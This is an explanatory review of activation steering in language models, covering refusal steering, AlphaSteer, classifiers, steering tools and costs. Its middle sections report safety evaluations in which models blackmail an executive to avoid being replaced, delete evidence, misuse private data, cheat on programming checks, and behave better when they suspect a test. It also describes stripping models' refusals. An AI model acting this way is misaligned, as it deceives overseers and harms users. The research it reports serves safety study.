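O'Brien and colleagues found that a model steered towards refusal gave more wrong answers in every category of MMLU and chose option C far more often than the other options. They found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so refusing questions does not explain the lower scores. One maths problem asked how many flats were empty in a building with 15 floors of 8 flats each, three-quarters of them occupied. The steered model answered 270, but the correct answer is 30.

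Accuracy barely changed when the model ran on the SAE's reconstructions without any clamping, so the SAE itself did not cause the drop. To test whether refusal features were especially harmful, the team steered with a philosophy feature that had also been active in the Molotov refusal. This could reduce accuracy even more, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from the steering method rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. Sprejer and colleagues likewise found large accuracy losses when Auto Steer changed only a model's style.

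O'Brien and colleagues do not explain the mechanism. A plausible explanation is that clamping makes a large change to the model's activations at every token, which later layers have to compensate for even when there is nothing to refuse. The change produces a refusal if the request contains some reason to refuse, and otherwise only interferes with the model's computation.

Anthropic had suggested multiplying a feature's existing value instead of clamping it, so that steering would have little effect when the feature is inactive. O'Brien and colleagues tried this, but it did not help. Multiplying by 250 cut MMLU accuracy to 43.7% and more than doubled refusals of safe XSTest requests, without increasing refusals of unsafe ones. The refusal feature is apparently weakly active on many ordinary questions.

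Mild clamping worked better on Llama 3.1 8B. Clamping one feature to 1.5 raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard requests from 59.8% to 72.8%, lowered MMLU by only 2.4 points and did not harm maths performance. Clamping it to 3, however, reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, to 7%.

### Steering only when a request looks harmful

If steering damages ordinary answers, an obvious remedy is to leave ordinary requests alone. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, do this with two vectors, one that detects harmful requests and one that causes refusal:

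1. Pair 100 harmless instructions with typical openings of refusals and of helpful replies. The main direction separating their activations is the refusal vector, v.
2. Compare 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with the same number of harmless ones to get a condition vector, c.
3. Search for the layer and threshold θ that best separate the two sets of prompts.
4. When a new request arrives, measure how well its activation h lines up with c. If the result is on the harmful side of θ, add αv to the activations from then on.

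The measure is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, the part of h that lies along c. If h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, steering would apply to this request but not to one with the activation (1, 4), which scores about 0.24. At some layers, harmful requests score lower than harmless ones, so the search also has to determine whether to treat scores above or below the threshold as harmful.

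Steering worked well on models with little safety training. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on Hermes 2 Pro and from 45.8% to 90.7% on Qwen 1.5, while refusals of harmless requests stayed below 2.5% on both. Llama 3.1 8B, with its ordinary safety training and no steering, refused 76.2% of the same harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones.

However, the harmless prompts for both training and testing came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The condition vector may therefore detect any prompt that does not resemble Alpaca. A later test on three other models supports this. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, found that conditional steering scored 0% on two sets of maths problems with all three, because it classified the problems as harmful and made the models refuse them.

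Refusal can also be useful in a product that should answer questions on only one subject. Lee and colleagues reversed the condition so that the model refused everything except, for example, health questions. This usually kept the model on its subject better than a prompt did, and worked best for subjects unlike the others.

### AlphaSteer's null-space constraint

AlphaSteer replaces the on-off switch with a matrix that computes a different push for each request. Sheng and colleagues designed it so that the push is close to zero for harmless requests:

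1. Compute a refusal vector r as a difference in means between harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmful prompts that it answers.
2. Record activations for about 14,000 harmless prompts and find the directions they hardly use. These directions form the null space.
3. Build a matrix P that keeps only the part of an activation in the null space.
4. Using 2,000 harmful prompts, fit a second matrix M so that MPh is as close as possible to r for each harmful activation h.

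The model then runs with

h → h + λMPh

where λ is the steering strength. Suppose harmless activations always have zero as their third number, and a harmful request produces (4, 1, 2). P reduces this to (0, 0, 2). If r is (2, 0, 0), M only has to move the third number into first place, and with λ = 1 the steered activation is (6, 1, 2). A harmless request at (4, 1, 0) becomes (0, 0, 0) after P, so nothing changes. Real activations use almost every direction a little, so Sheng and colleagues treat the 60% that harmless prompts use least as if they were empty.

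The method was tested against seven kinds of jailbreak absent from its training data. The table also includes results for conditional steering and for adding the refusal vector to every request.

| Model | Method | Jailbreaks refused | Safe XSTest requests answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No steering | 48% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal vector on every request | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
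| Llama-3.1-8B | Conditional steering | 81% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlphaSteer | 92% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No steering | 21% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal vector on every request | 100% | 71.6% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Conditional steering | 67% | 93.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaSteer | 97% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | No steering | 25% | 82.0% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Refusal vector on every request | 99% | 6.0% | 0% |
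| Gemma-2-9B | Conditional steering | 73% | 76.4% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlphaSteer | 98% | 79.2% | 79% |

These results are very good, and far better than those from clamping a refusal feature. With AlphaSteer, Llama also refused 95.5% of the prompts generated by an automated attack with full access to the steered model, compared with 57.5% without steering and 79.5% with the fixed vector. This test covered only one type of attack, with 200 rounds of optimisation.

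The method needs plenty of harmless examples. Cutting them from 14,000 to 3,000 lowered Llama's average score on four tests of ordinary use from 67.3 to 52.9. The method can also be sensitive to the steering strength, λ. Against one attack that scrambles the request's characters, Llama refused 2% of prompts at λ = 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5. The common attacks were already failing at 0.4, so a developer who stopped there for that reason would have left the model open to this one.

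Later papers are less favorable to AlphaSteer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports a retest in which AlphaSteer had a worse trade-off than a newer method on all three models tested, most clearly on Qwen2.5-7B. The newer method computes a single steering strength for each token. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) objects that methods like AlphaSteer assume a linear rule learned from limited examples will also cover new attacks and unfamiliar harmless requests. Sheng and colleagues did not test reasoning models or models with more than 9 billion parameters.

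### Prompts, safety training and classifiers

Sheng and colleagues also compared AlphaSteer with safety training by fine-tuning Llama on the same amount of data to refuse harmful prompts. The fine-tuned model refused 69% of jailbreaks, compared with AlphaSteer's 92%, and its accuracy on a harder maths test fell from 45% to 27%. Fine-tuning took 20 minutes, while AlphaSteer took 90 seconds. This is good evidence that AlphaSteer beats brief refusal training, but a laboratory's full safety training is much more extensive, and AlphaSteer started from models that had already been through it. Models fine-tuned for safety also tend to refuse too much, especially in legitimate security work such as analysing malware, according to a finding cited in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026).

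The more important alternative is a separate classifier that checks each request before the model answers. O'Brien and colleagues used one to decide when to steer, clamping their main feature to 12 only if the classifier flagged the request as unsafe. The model then refused 85.9% of unsafe Wild Guard requests and 9.1% of safe ones, and scored 66.2% on MMLU and 84.7% on GSM8K. This is a much better balance than constant steering or the safety prompt achieved.

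But once a classifier has flagged a request, the developer can return a standard refusal instead of steering the model. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this, but it would have to stop at least as many unsafe requests as their combination of classifier and steering did. It would refuse every flagged request, whereas a steered model might still answer some, and unflagged requests would go to the same unsteered model either way. However, it would also refuse every safe request the classifier flagged by mistake, some of which a steered model would have answered.

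A classifier is therefore the better practical choice for most products, on top of the model's existing safety training. It does not change the model's answers to unflagged requests, and it works with models whose internals the developer cannot access. Goodfire filtered requests and replies on Ember, although it had promoted steering as a defence against jailbreaks. Jailbreaks can get past classifiers too, but a system that steers only flagged requests has the same weakness. The 85.9% figure may overstate the classifier's performance, since the same researchers created both the classifier and the Wild Guard test.

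As O'Brien and colleagues suggest, steering could still be useful for borderline requests, where the classifier's confidence is low and a flat refusal would often be wrong. AlphaSteer is also worth testing on a small open model with weak safety training, if the developer has software that can run steered models and enough harmless examples from the product's users.

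## Steering as a test instrument inside AI laboratories

In a product, a classifier or a well-written prompt can do most of what steering offers, but Anthropic uses steering to test its models before release, where a prompt is a poor substitute. Its evaluators put a model in invented situations that give it an incentive to misbehave, such as by destroying evidence, and count how often it does. If the model recognises the situation as a test, it may behave well for that reason alone, so a good score is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

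Evaluators could tell the model in the prompt that the situation is real, but a suspicious model has no reason to believe this, and the assurance might make the test more obvious. Editing the model's written reasoning is more effective. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research of models that reason in writing before they act. Covert misbehaviour became more common when the researchers removed remarks about testing from the reasoning, and less common when they added them. Evaluators can't edit a suspicion that the model never writes down, but they can use steering to weaken the model's internal representation of it.

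### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety testing report the company published with the model in 2025, describes the method in detail. The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios in which the model could do something unethical for its own benefit. Without steering, the model said it might be in a test more than 80% of the time, and it never took a misaligned action, one that goes against its developers' intentions.

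The researchers picked 14 vectors that they had some reason to associate with test awareness:

- four SAE features that had become more active on such tests during training, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content"
- six other SAE features, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream"
- four vectors from pairs of opposite prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario"

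Each prompt-pair vector is a difference in means with one example on each side, taken at the last token. The researchers suppressed one vector at a time by steering against it at every token. They chose the steering strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that did not badly damage the text, and used a classifier to discard garbled replies.

All 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of the honeypots, and most of the others gave rates of 1–5% or zero. The researchers repeated the experiment on two other tests:

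| Test | Mentions of testing, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Highest misaligned rate when steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The research sabotage test had only 50 prompts, so a few per cent means one or a few replies, which is hard to distinguish from none. The honeypot result is more solid because the researchers ran a control in which they suppressed ten random SAE features, scaled to the same size as the chosen ones. With those features suppressed, the model mentioned testing somewhat less often but never took a misaligned action. The control is less informative about the prompt-pair vectors because the researchers did not scale those to a standard size, so some of them may have disturbed the model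 more than the random features did.

One of Anthropic's clearest examples uses a prompt-pair vector that contrasts an AI "undergoing testing" with one "having a conversation". The model played an assistant that had been sharing its company's techniques with students and then learned that a compliance scan was due. Without steering, it refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test. With the vector suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken suspicion of a test had contributed to the refusal. However, the steered model was unusual in not reasoning about the deletion, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

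In a second experiment, another model ran longer conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, Claude trained a content filter on private user data marked "do not use", even though it wrote that this violated the policy. That makes impaired reasoning a less likely explanation for this case. Suppressing this feature, or the vector contrasting fiction with reality, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. Claude mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

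The steered model behaved no worse in either experiment than the older Claude Sonnet 4 did without steering. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also improved. If anything, the comparison puts Sonnet 4.5 at a disadvantage, because only that model was steered. With some vectors suppressed, however, an earlier training snapshot misbehaved on the honeypots more often than Sonnet 4.

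In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says the work was one of the case studies that influenced how he thinks interpretability research should proceed. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic used the approach again in April 2026, suppressing internal signs of test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview and studying the effect on its behaviour.

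Test awareness has since become more common. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two models Anthropic released in November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this suspicion makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

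### Emotion vectors, blackmail and cheating

Evaluators can also strengthen a representation to find out whether it causes bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) does this with vectors for 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding". The researchers built the vectors in three steps:

1. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories in which characters experience each emotion.
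2. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations.
3. They identified the pattern of activity characteristic of each emotion.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes a test in which a user reported taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asked for advice. As the dose rose from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Anthropic stresses that none of this shows whether the model feels anything.

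In the blackmail test, the model works as a company's email assistant. Its input shows that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The model used blackmail in 22% of attempts without steering and in 72% with the "desperate" vector raised. Raising the "calm" vector lowered the rate. These figures come from an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic never released, and the released model rarely uses blackmail.

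A moderate increase in "anger" raised the rate of blackmail, but at high strength the model instead told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Lowering "nervous" also increased blackmail.

In the second test, the model was given programming tasks that had no honest solution, but it could pass the automated checks by cheating. In one task, it had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. It identified a mathematical property shared by all the lists in the checks and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. Raising "desperate" increased the rate of cheating from 5% to nearly 70%, according to *The Method Actors*, a personal write-up of the study. Raising "calm" reduced the rate.

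When the researchers lowered "calm", the model cheated more and its text was full of outbursts in capital letters. Raising "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so its tone gave readers no warning.

A prompt would be a poor way to run this experiment because a model told that it was desperate might cheat as part of playing that role. The vectors have a related weakness, since desperate characters in stories often act recklessly and a vector derived from those stories may represent recklessness as well as desperation.

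A feature with a pleasant label can still have harmful effects. *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports that positive emotions made that model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Anthropic's earlier bias study also found that a feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect.

### What an artificial push can establish

These experiments show that changing a representation can change behaviour. They are weaker evidence about what the representation does in ordinary use, because steering can push a model into states it would never reach otherwise. Suppose three tokens contain 0, 1 and 6 units of a "this is a test" direction. Subtracting 4 units from each leaves −4, −3 and 2. The first two values may be lower than any that occur without steering, while the third token still contains 2 units of the direction.

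A misaligned action after such a change could therefore come from the model's loss of suspicion or from its unnatural state. The random features show that equally strong steering does not always cause misbehaviour, but steering with these particular vectors might still cause it for a reason other than lost suspicion. For example, a vector might combine test awareness with ethical behaviour, so that suppressing one also suppresses the other. Anthropic cannot exclude this but considers it less likely because the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad conduct.

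A model that behaves well under steering may still be unsafe, because it may represent the test in another direction that the evaluators did not suppress. The 8–9% rate does not predict how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the researchers tuned the steering strength to get a large effect and used scenarios written to tempt the model.

The best remedy is to check whether the same representations matter without steering. Anthropic sampled ten unsteered replies from the earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 for each of the 100 honeypots. Among the replies that did not mention a test, the activity of four test-awareness features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. The features therefore seem to play some role in the model's unsteered behaviour, but they explain only a small part of its variation.

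Anthropic also looked for hidden test awareness without changing any activations. It compared the scores that two models give each possible next token, and exaggerated the difference:

amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)

If Claude Sonnet 4 gives a token a score of 2 and Sonnet 4.5 gives it 3, the amplified score with α = 1 is 4. Sampling tokens from the amplified scores produced more remarks about testing, including in a scenario where the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had made none. This suggests that the newer model was already closer to voicing suspicion than its ordinary replies indicated, but not that the suspicion affected its behavior.

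There is stronger evidence that the model enters the state linked to the "desperate" vector without steering, at least to some degree. In an unsteered run of the programming test, the vector's activity rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating and fell once its shortcut had passed the checks. Steering shows that such states can cause cheating, but the cheating rate under steering does not measure how much of the model's ordinary cheating is due to desperation.

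### Reading activations without changing them

Reading a model's activations avoids these problems because it does not change how the model runs. It can show that a representation is active, but not whether the representation affects behaviour. Researchers can therefore use reading to find a suspicious pattern and steering to test what it does.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to interpret activations without a list of features. It uses two copies of the language model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, which encourages descriptions that contain the right information. The training does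 not directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked important findings by other means.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method on the model in a version of the blackmail test. Opus refused to blackmail anyone and gave ethical reasons without mentioning a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The Decoder reports that the method detected test awareness more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model stated such awareness close to 0% of the time in most of them.

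Anthropic also reads activations on a large scale. *White-Box Interpretability* describes an automated system that searched training transcripts for feature activations in the top 1%. It found episodes where the model manipulated people or bypassed security. In one episode, a feature for guilt and shame was active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

Anthropic's interpretability team also wants to catch bad behaviour as it happens, in training and in real use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that monitors that read only the text may miss more as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect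 activations directly. These monitors do not have to alter the activations, so they can run on every conversation without making the answers worse.

### The steered safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has also said that it would steer a released product, to make it less useful for certain work. Claude Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026, included a safeguard against people using the model to develop advanced AI, for example by designing systems for training models across many machines. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the original system card said that Fable 5 would give less effective help with such requests, and it listed steering vectors, changes to the prompt and a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute as ways of doing this. Because Anthropic listed the three methods together, it is unclear how much steering contributed.

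Users would not have known when the safeguard was active. According to the original wording, which a reader copied into Hacker News' *System Card* discussion, these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Steering suits that purpose because it leaves no instruction in the conversation for the model to repeat. Its usual drawback is that it makes the model worse at hard tasks, but here that was also the intended effect.

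Apart from the one-day Golden Gate Claude demonstration, this appears to be the only time a large laboratory has announced it would steer a model available to the general public. None appears to have announced steering a released model to improve its answers.

Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard within 48 hours, after a strongly negative reaction, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In the 11 June changelog of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a previous version described the initial safeguard. Now, when a classifier flags a request about developing advanced AI, the request passes to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and users can see that this model is answering.

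## Steering on locally run models

Only Anthropic can access Claude's internals, and Goodfire has ended Ember's public API, so most developers who want to steer a strong model now have to run one themselves. This became easier in May 2026, when Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the database Redis, released DwarfStar 4, a free program for running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The program has included steering since its first release.

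Audrey Tang, who offers a ready-made package of the model and program for Macs, says the model has 284 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion for each token. Sanfilippo compressed most of the weights to about two bits each so the model fits on a computer with 96 or 128 GB of memory. He wrote on his blog, antirez, that it was the first local model he had used for serious work he would normally give to Claude or GPT.

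### Building and applying a verbosity vector

DwarfStar's steering guide, *Directional Steering*, uses verbosity as its example. The user builds the vector as follows:

1. Write 100 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same information, one tersely and the other in detail.
2. Run a script that feeds them to the model and records the output of each layer's feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.
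3. The script subtracts the average for the detailed prompts from the average for the terse ones, scales the result to length one for each layer, and saves it.

This is a difference in means with one direction for each of the model's 43 layers. The whole file takes up about 0.7 MB. To apply it, the user starts the program with the file and a scale s, and at each layer the program changes the feed-forward output y to

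y → y − s(d · y)d

where d is that layer's direction. Suppose d is (0.6, 0.8) and y is (5, 0), so that y contains 3 units of the direction. With s = 1, y becomes (3.2, −2.4), which contains none of it. With s = −1, y becomes (6.8, 2.4), which contains 6 units.

Most steering methods add the same vector regardless of the activation, whereas DwarfStar multiplies the activation's existing component along the steering direction by 1 − s, where s is the scale. The guide says that negative scales make answers shorter because the direction points towards terseness. According to the formula, this should happen only where the component is positive. At a scale of −1, a token with a component of −3 would move to −6, further towards verbosity.

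The published results are a handful of single replies. When asked why databases use indexes, the model wrote 136 words without steering, 67 at a scale of −1 and 140 at a scale of 1, so a step towards terseness changed the length far more than a step the other way. When asked what DNS does, it wrote 44 words without steering and 171 at a scale of 2. The guide's example commands cap replies at 160 to 220 tokens, which may have cut some of the longer answers short.

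The guide recommends starting with a scale between −1 and 2 and provides a script for trying several scales on a fixed set of prompts. At −2 or −3, the model can start repeating itself. The guide does not compare steering with asking the model for a short answer.

### Goedecke's argument

The software engineer Sean Goedecke took up that comparison within days of DwarfStar's release, in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*. He calls steering a "middle class" idea, beneath the large laboratories, which can train a model to behave differently, and out of reach for everyone else. Customers who use a model through an API cannot change its activations, and until recently no open model was good enough to be worth the trouble. Prompts already achieve most simple effects, and he describes DwarfStar's verbosity example as a toy that anyone could reproduce by asking the model.

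Goedecke considers two ways in which steering might still be useful. The first is to steer with a concept that nobody can prompt for, such as intelligence. Telling a model that it is an expert used to help, but current models already behave that way. He doubts that a vector would do better, because whatever makes a model intelligent may be spread across nearly all its weights, and finding it would amount to training a smarter model. The second is to compress a very long prompt, such as a company's entire codebase, into a vector. He expects this to require full fine-tuning, and notes that even fine-tuning on a codebase has mostly failed.

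Readers replied that Sanfilippo had missed the most popular use of steering, removing a model's refusals, and he added their point to the post. Developers train these refusals into the model, and a prompt often cannot remove them. One reader said people already make "uncensored" versions of open models by removing the refusal direction from the weights. Sanfilippo answered that changing the weights can damage a model's abilities more than steering does, because a user can leave steering off until it is needed. This is plausible, but he gave no measurements.

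Removing refusals is an exception to Goedecke's third point, but most companies would not want it in a product, and it makes open models easier to misuse. The mid-2026 documentation *DwarfStar* suggests tamer uses, such as discouraging a car rental company's chatbot from answering programming questions, though a developer could try a sentence in the system prompt first.

### What appeared in six months

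Goedecke wrote that any practical applications of steering should appear within six months, a period that ended in mid-November. The tools had improved by then, but no widely used product that depends on steering seems to have emerged. He also claimed that laboratories would always rather train a model than steer it. Anthropic's short-lived plan to steer Claude Fable 5 is only a partial exception, because its purpose was to make the model less helpful.

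DwarfStar has kept and extended the feature. As of late November, its main documentation page, *ds4*, lists steering for DeepSeek V4 Flash and for GLM 5.3 Flash, another open model. The user can type a command during a chat or coding session to change the scale, and the new value applies from the next token. The program also runs newer models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but the page does not list steering for them. Goedecke had wondered whether such programs would come with a library of ready-made features, but the page describes only how to load a vector file.

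In May, the GitHub user Chida82 (2026) proposed in *Teacher-Forced Directional Steering* to build vectors from the first words of an answer rather than from the prompt alone, and to let the steering strength fade. Chida82 tested this with a question about important events in China in 1989. A constant scale of −2 still produced a refusal, and −3 produced a flawed answer. Starting at −3 and fading to −0.1 over 30 tokens produced the information Chida82 wanted. This fits Zhu and Zhu's finding that steering the start of a reply is often enough. However, Chida82 reported that some dates were wrong until a different fading curve corrected most of them, so a model that has stopped refusing may still be making things up.

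### IBM's toolkit

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a free library from IBM Research that makes it easier to find out whether steering is worth using. The library puts four kinds of control behind one interface: changing the prompt, the weights, the activations and attention, or the way the model picks its output. A developer can run a prompt, a fine-tuned model and a steering vector on the same task with the same scoring, or combine them in a pipeline.

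In one demonstration, a sycophancy vector was subtracted at layer 15 of Llama 2 7B. A user who had introduced herself as a renowned researcher asked whether the model agreed with a claim about her field. Without steering, the model agreed and cited her profile, whereas with steering it said that it had no personal opinions and that experts had reached no consensus. The steered answer is less sycophantic, but it also avoids the question.

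The library can also test a range of values for a setting automatically. Miehling and colleagues did this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using PASTA, a method that increases the model's attention to the instructions in its prompt. Strengths of about 10 to 15 worked best. Above that range, the replies got worse and the model followed the instructions less well. In another test, combining PASTA with a method that searches among possible outputs balanced truthfulness and informativeness better than either method alone.

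### A company's steered playground

Ramp, which sells expense-management software, built a website where anyone can name a concept and chat with a model steered towards it. In *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground*, Ramp is unusually open about what went wrong. The system makes each steering vector from about 70 pairs of sentences that share a structure but differ in subject, such as one about tracking receipts and one about tracking workouts.

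The first version used Qwen 2.5 7B and had three problems. Under strong steering, the model switched to Mandarin in the middle of a reply about pizza. It also became incoherent quickly, especially with abstract concepts. The team had also chosen the low, medium and strong settings using the concept "Ramp" and reused them for all other concepts, but a strength that suited expense management could ruin a conversation about 17th-century Dutch painting.

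Ramp switched to Gemma 3 27B, which stayed in English and tolerated steering better, but the old layers and strengths steered it far too strongly. The team then tested eight sets of layers, five strengths, four concepts and eight prompts, for a total of 1,280 replies, and had an LLM judge score them. Steering five layers spaced through the middle of the model produced no unusable replies, even at the highest strength, 0.75. Steering a block of 12 later layers made 83% of replies unusable at 0.55, and steering all 38 candidate layers made 73% unusable at 0.35.

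The five chosen layers all use global attention, which can draw on the entire conversation, while most of Gemma's layers attend to only the last 1,024 tokens. Ramp attributes part of the result to this difference. But steering 12 or 38 layers at the same strength also changes the model more in total, so comparing the five layers with these larger blocks does not isolate the effect of global attention. Ramp presents the outcome as a practical default, not a general law.

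The calibration problem is only partly solved. Ramp found that vectors for abstract concepts tend to be shorter than those for concrete ones, so the same multiplier has a weaker effect for abstract concepts. Ramp still offers the same three settings for every concept, and the strongest, 1.0, is higher than any value in the sweep. Scaling every vector to the same length, as DwarfStar does, would remove one source of the variation.

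Ramp calls its steering playground an experimental project that earns no revenue, although ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) calls it production-ready. Because the project earns no revenue, Ramp does not keep GPUs running when nobody is using them. Loading the model from scratch took 60 to 120 seconds. Restoring a saved copy of the GPU's memory cut the wait to 5 to 12 seconds, which is tolerable for a playground but slow for a customer service chat.

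### Different vectors for different users

Steering is also harder for a service with many customers, because one user may want a warm tone at the same time as another wants a brief one. Serving software saves money by processing many requests together in a batch, but if it adds a single vector to the whole batch, every user gets the same tone.

*vLLM-Lens*, the UK government's add-on for the widely used serving program vLLM, applies a separate steering vector to each request in a batch. Before a layer's activations pass to the next layer, the add-on looks up where each request begins and ends in the batch and changes only the rows for that request's tokens. If the first four rows belong to one user and the next five to another, it can apply a "warm" vector to rows one to four and a "brief" vector to rows five to nine. When a model is split so that several GPUs share the work of each layer,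 they all have to make the same change.

Its developers built it for research, and it works on models with up to a trillion parameters. In a test that recorded activations without steering, it was about 20% slower than vLLM alone but about eight times as fast as the standard Hugging Face software, on which IBM's toolkit is based. *EasySteer* (2025) presents another fast steering framework, which includes ready-made vectors for eight areas, including safety, reasoning and style.

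Adding a steering vector takes almost no arithmetic, but the software that adds it can still slow the model down. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) reports about 15 milliseconds per token with activation steering and 10 without it, and a wider gap with larger batches. The extra time presumably comes from interrupting the model's optimised calculations, so better software should reduce it.

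Steering also complicates caching. A server normally processes a shared system prompt once and reuses the stored result for every user. If a steering vector also acts on the system prompt, the stored result is valid only for that vector and strength, so the server needs a separate copy for each setting. Steering only the reply avoids the extra copies.

DwarfStar's server processed one request at a time in mid-2026, but by November it could serve 16 sessions at once on a machine with eight GPUs. Chida82 was working on a way for each request to specify which of the vectors already in memory to use.

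### What saving prompt tokens is worth

The saving from replacing a written instruction with a vector is easy to calculate. In July 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens, according to Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*. A 300-token instruction sent with a million requests comes to 300 million tokens:

300 × $0.14 = $42

Any discount for caching would lower that price further. If an engineer costs $100 an hour and spends eight hours making and testing a vector, it would take about 19 million requests to recover the $800. This assumes that steering costs nothing to run, but the developer would have to give up the cheap shared API and host the model. If a suitable server costs $10 an hour, $42 pays for about four hours.

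An instruction slows the start of a reply. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* estimates that when a 100-token instruction accompanies a 20-token request, the instruction accounts for about 84% of the computation used to read the input, but only 0.41% of the computation for each token the model then writes. Running a model locally incurs no charge per token, and DwarfStar can store the processed instruction and reuse it.

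The saving grows with the length of the prompt. Sending 100,000 tokens of a codebase with each of a million requests would cost $14,000, enough to justify some engineering. But Goedecke doubts that a vector could replace a codebase in the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a single direction failed to capture even some short formatting instructions.

Computing a steering vector takes little time. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) puts the training compute for ReFT-r1, the best single-vector method in the original AxBench, at about 666 trillion operations per concept, which a data-centre GPU can do in seconds. Most of the effort goes into choosing the examples, finding the right layers and strength, and checking that nothing else has broken. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* proposes shortening the search for a strength by predicting early in a reply whether steering will succeed.

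The developer has to repeat much of this work for each new model. DeepSeek released an updated V4 Flash in July, and DwarfStar was running V4.1 Flash by November. According to its documentation, DwarfStar may drop a model when a better one arrives. The developer also has to retest prompts after such a change, but can paste the same words into the new model. A vector made for one model's activations doesn't have the same meaning in another's, and Ramp's move from Qwen to Gemma required new layers as well as new strengths.
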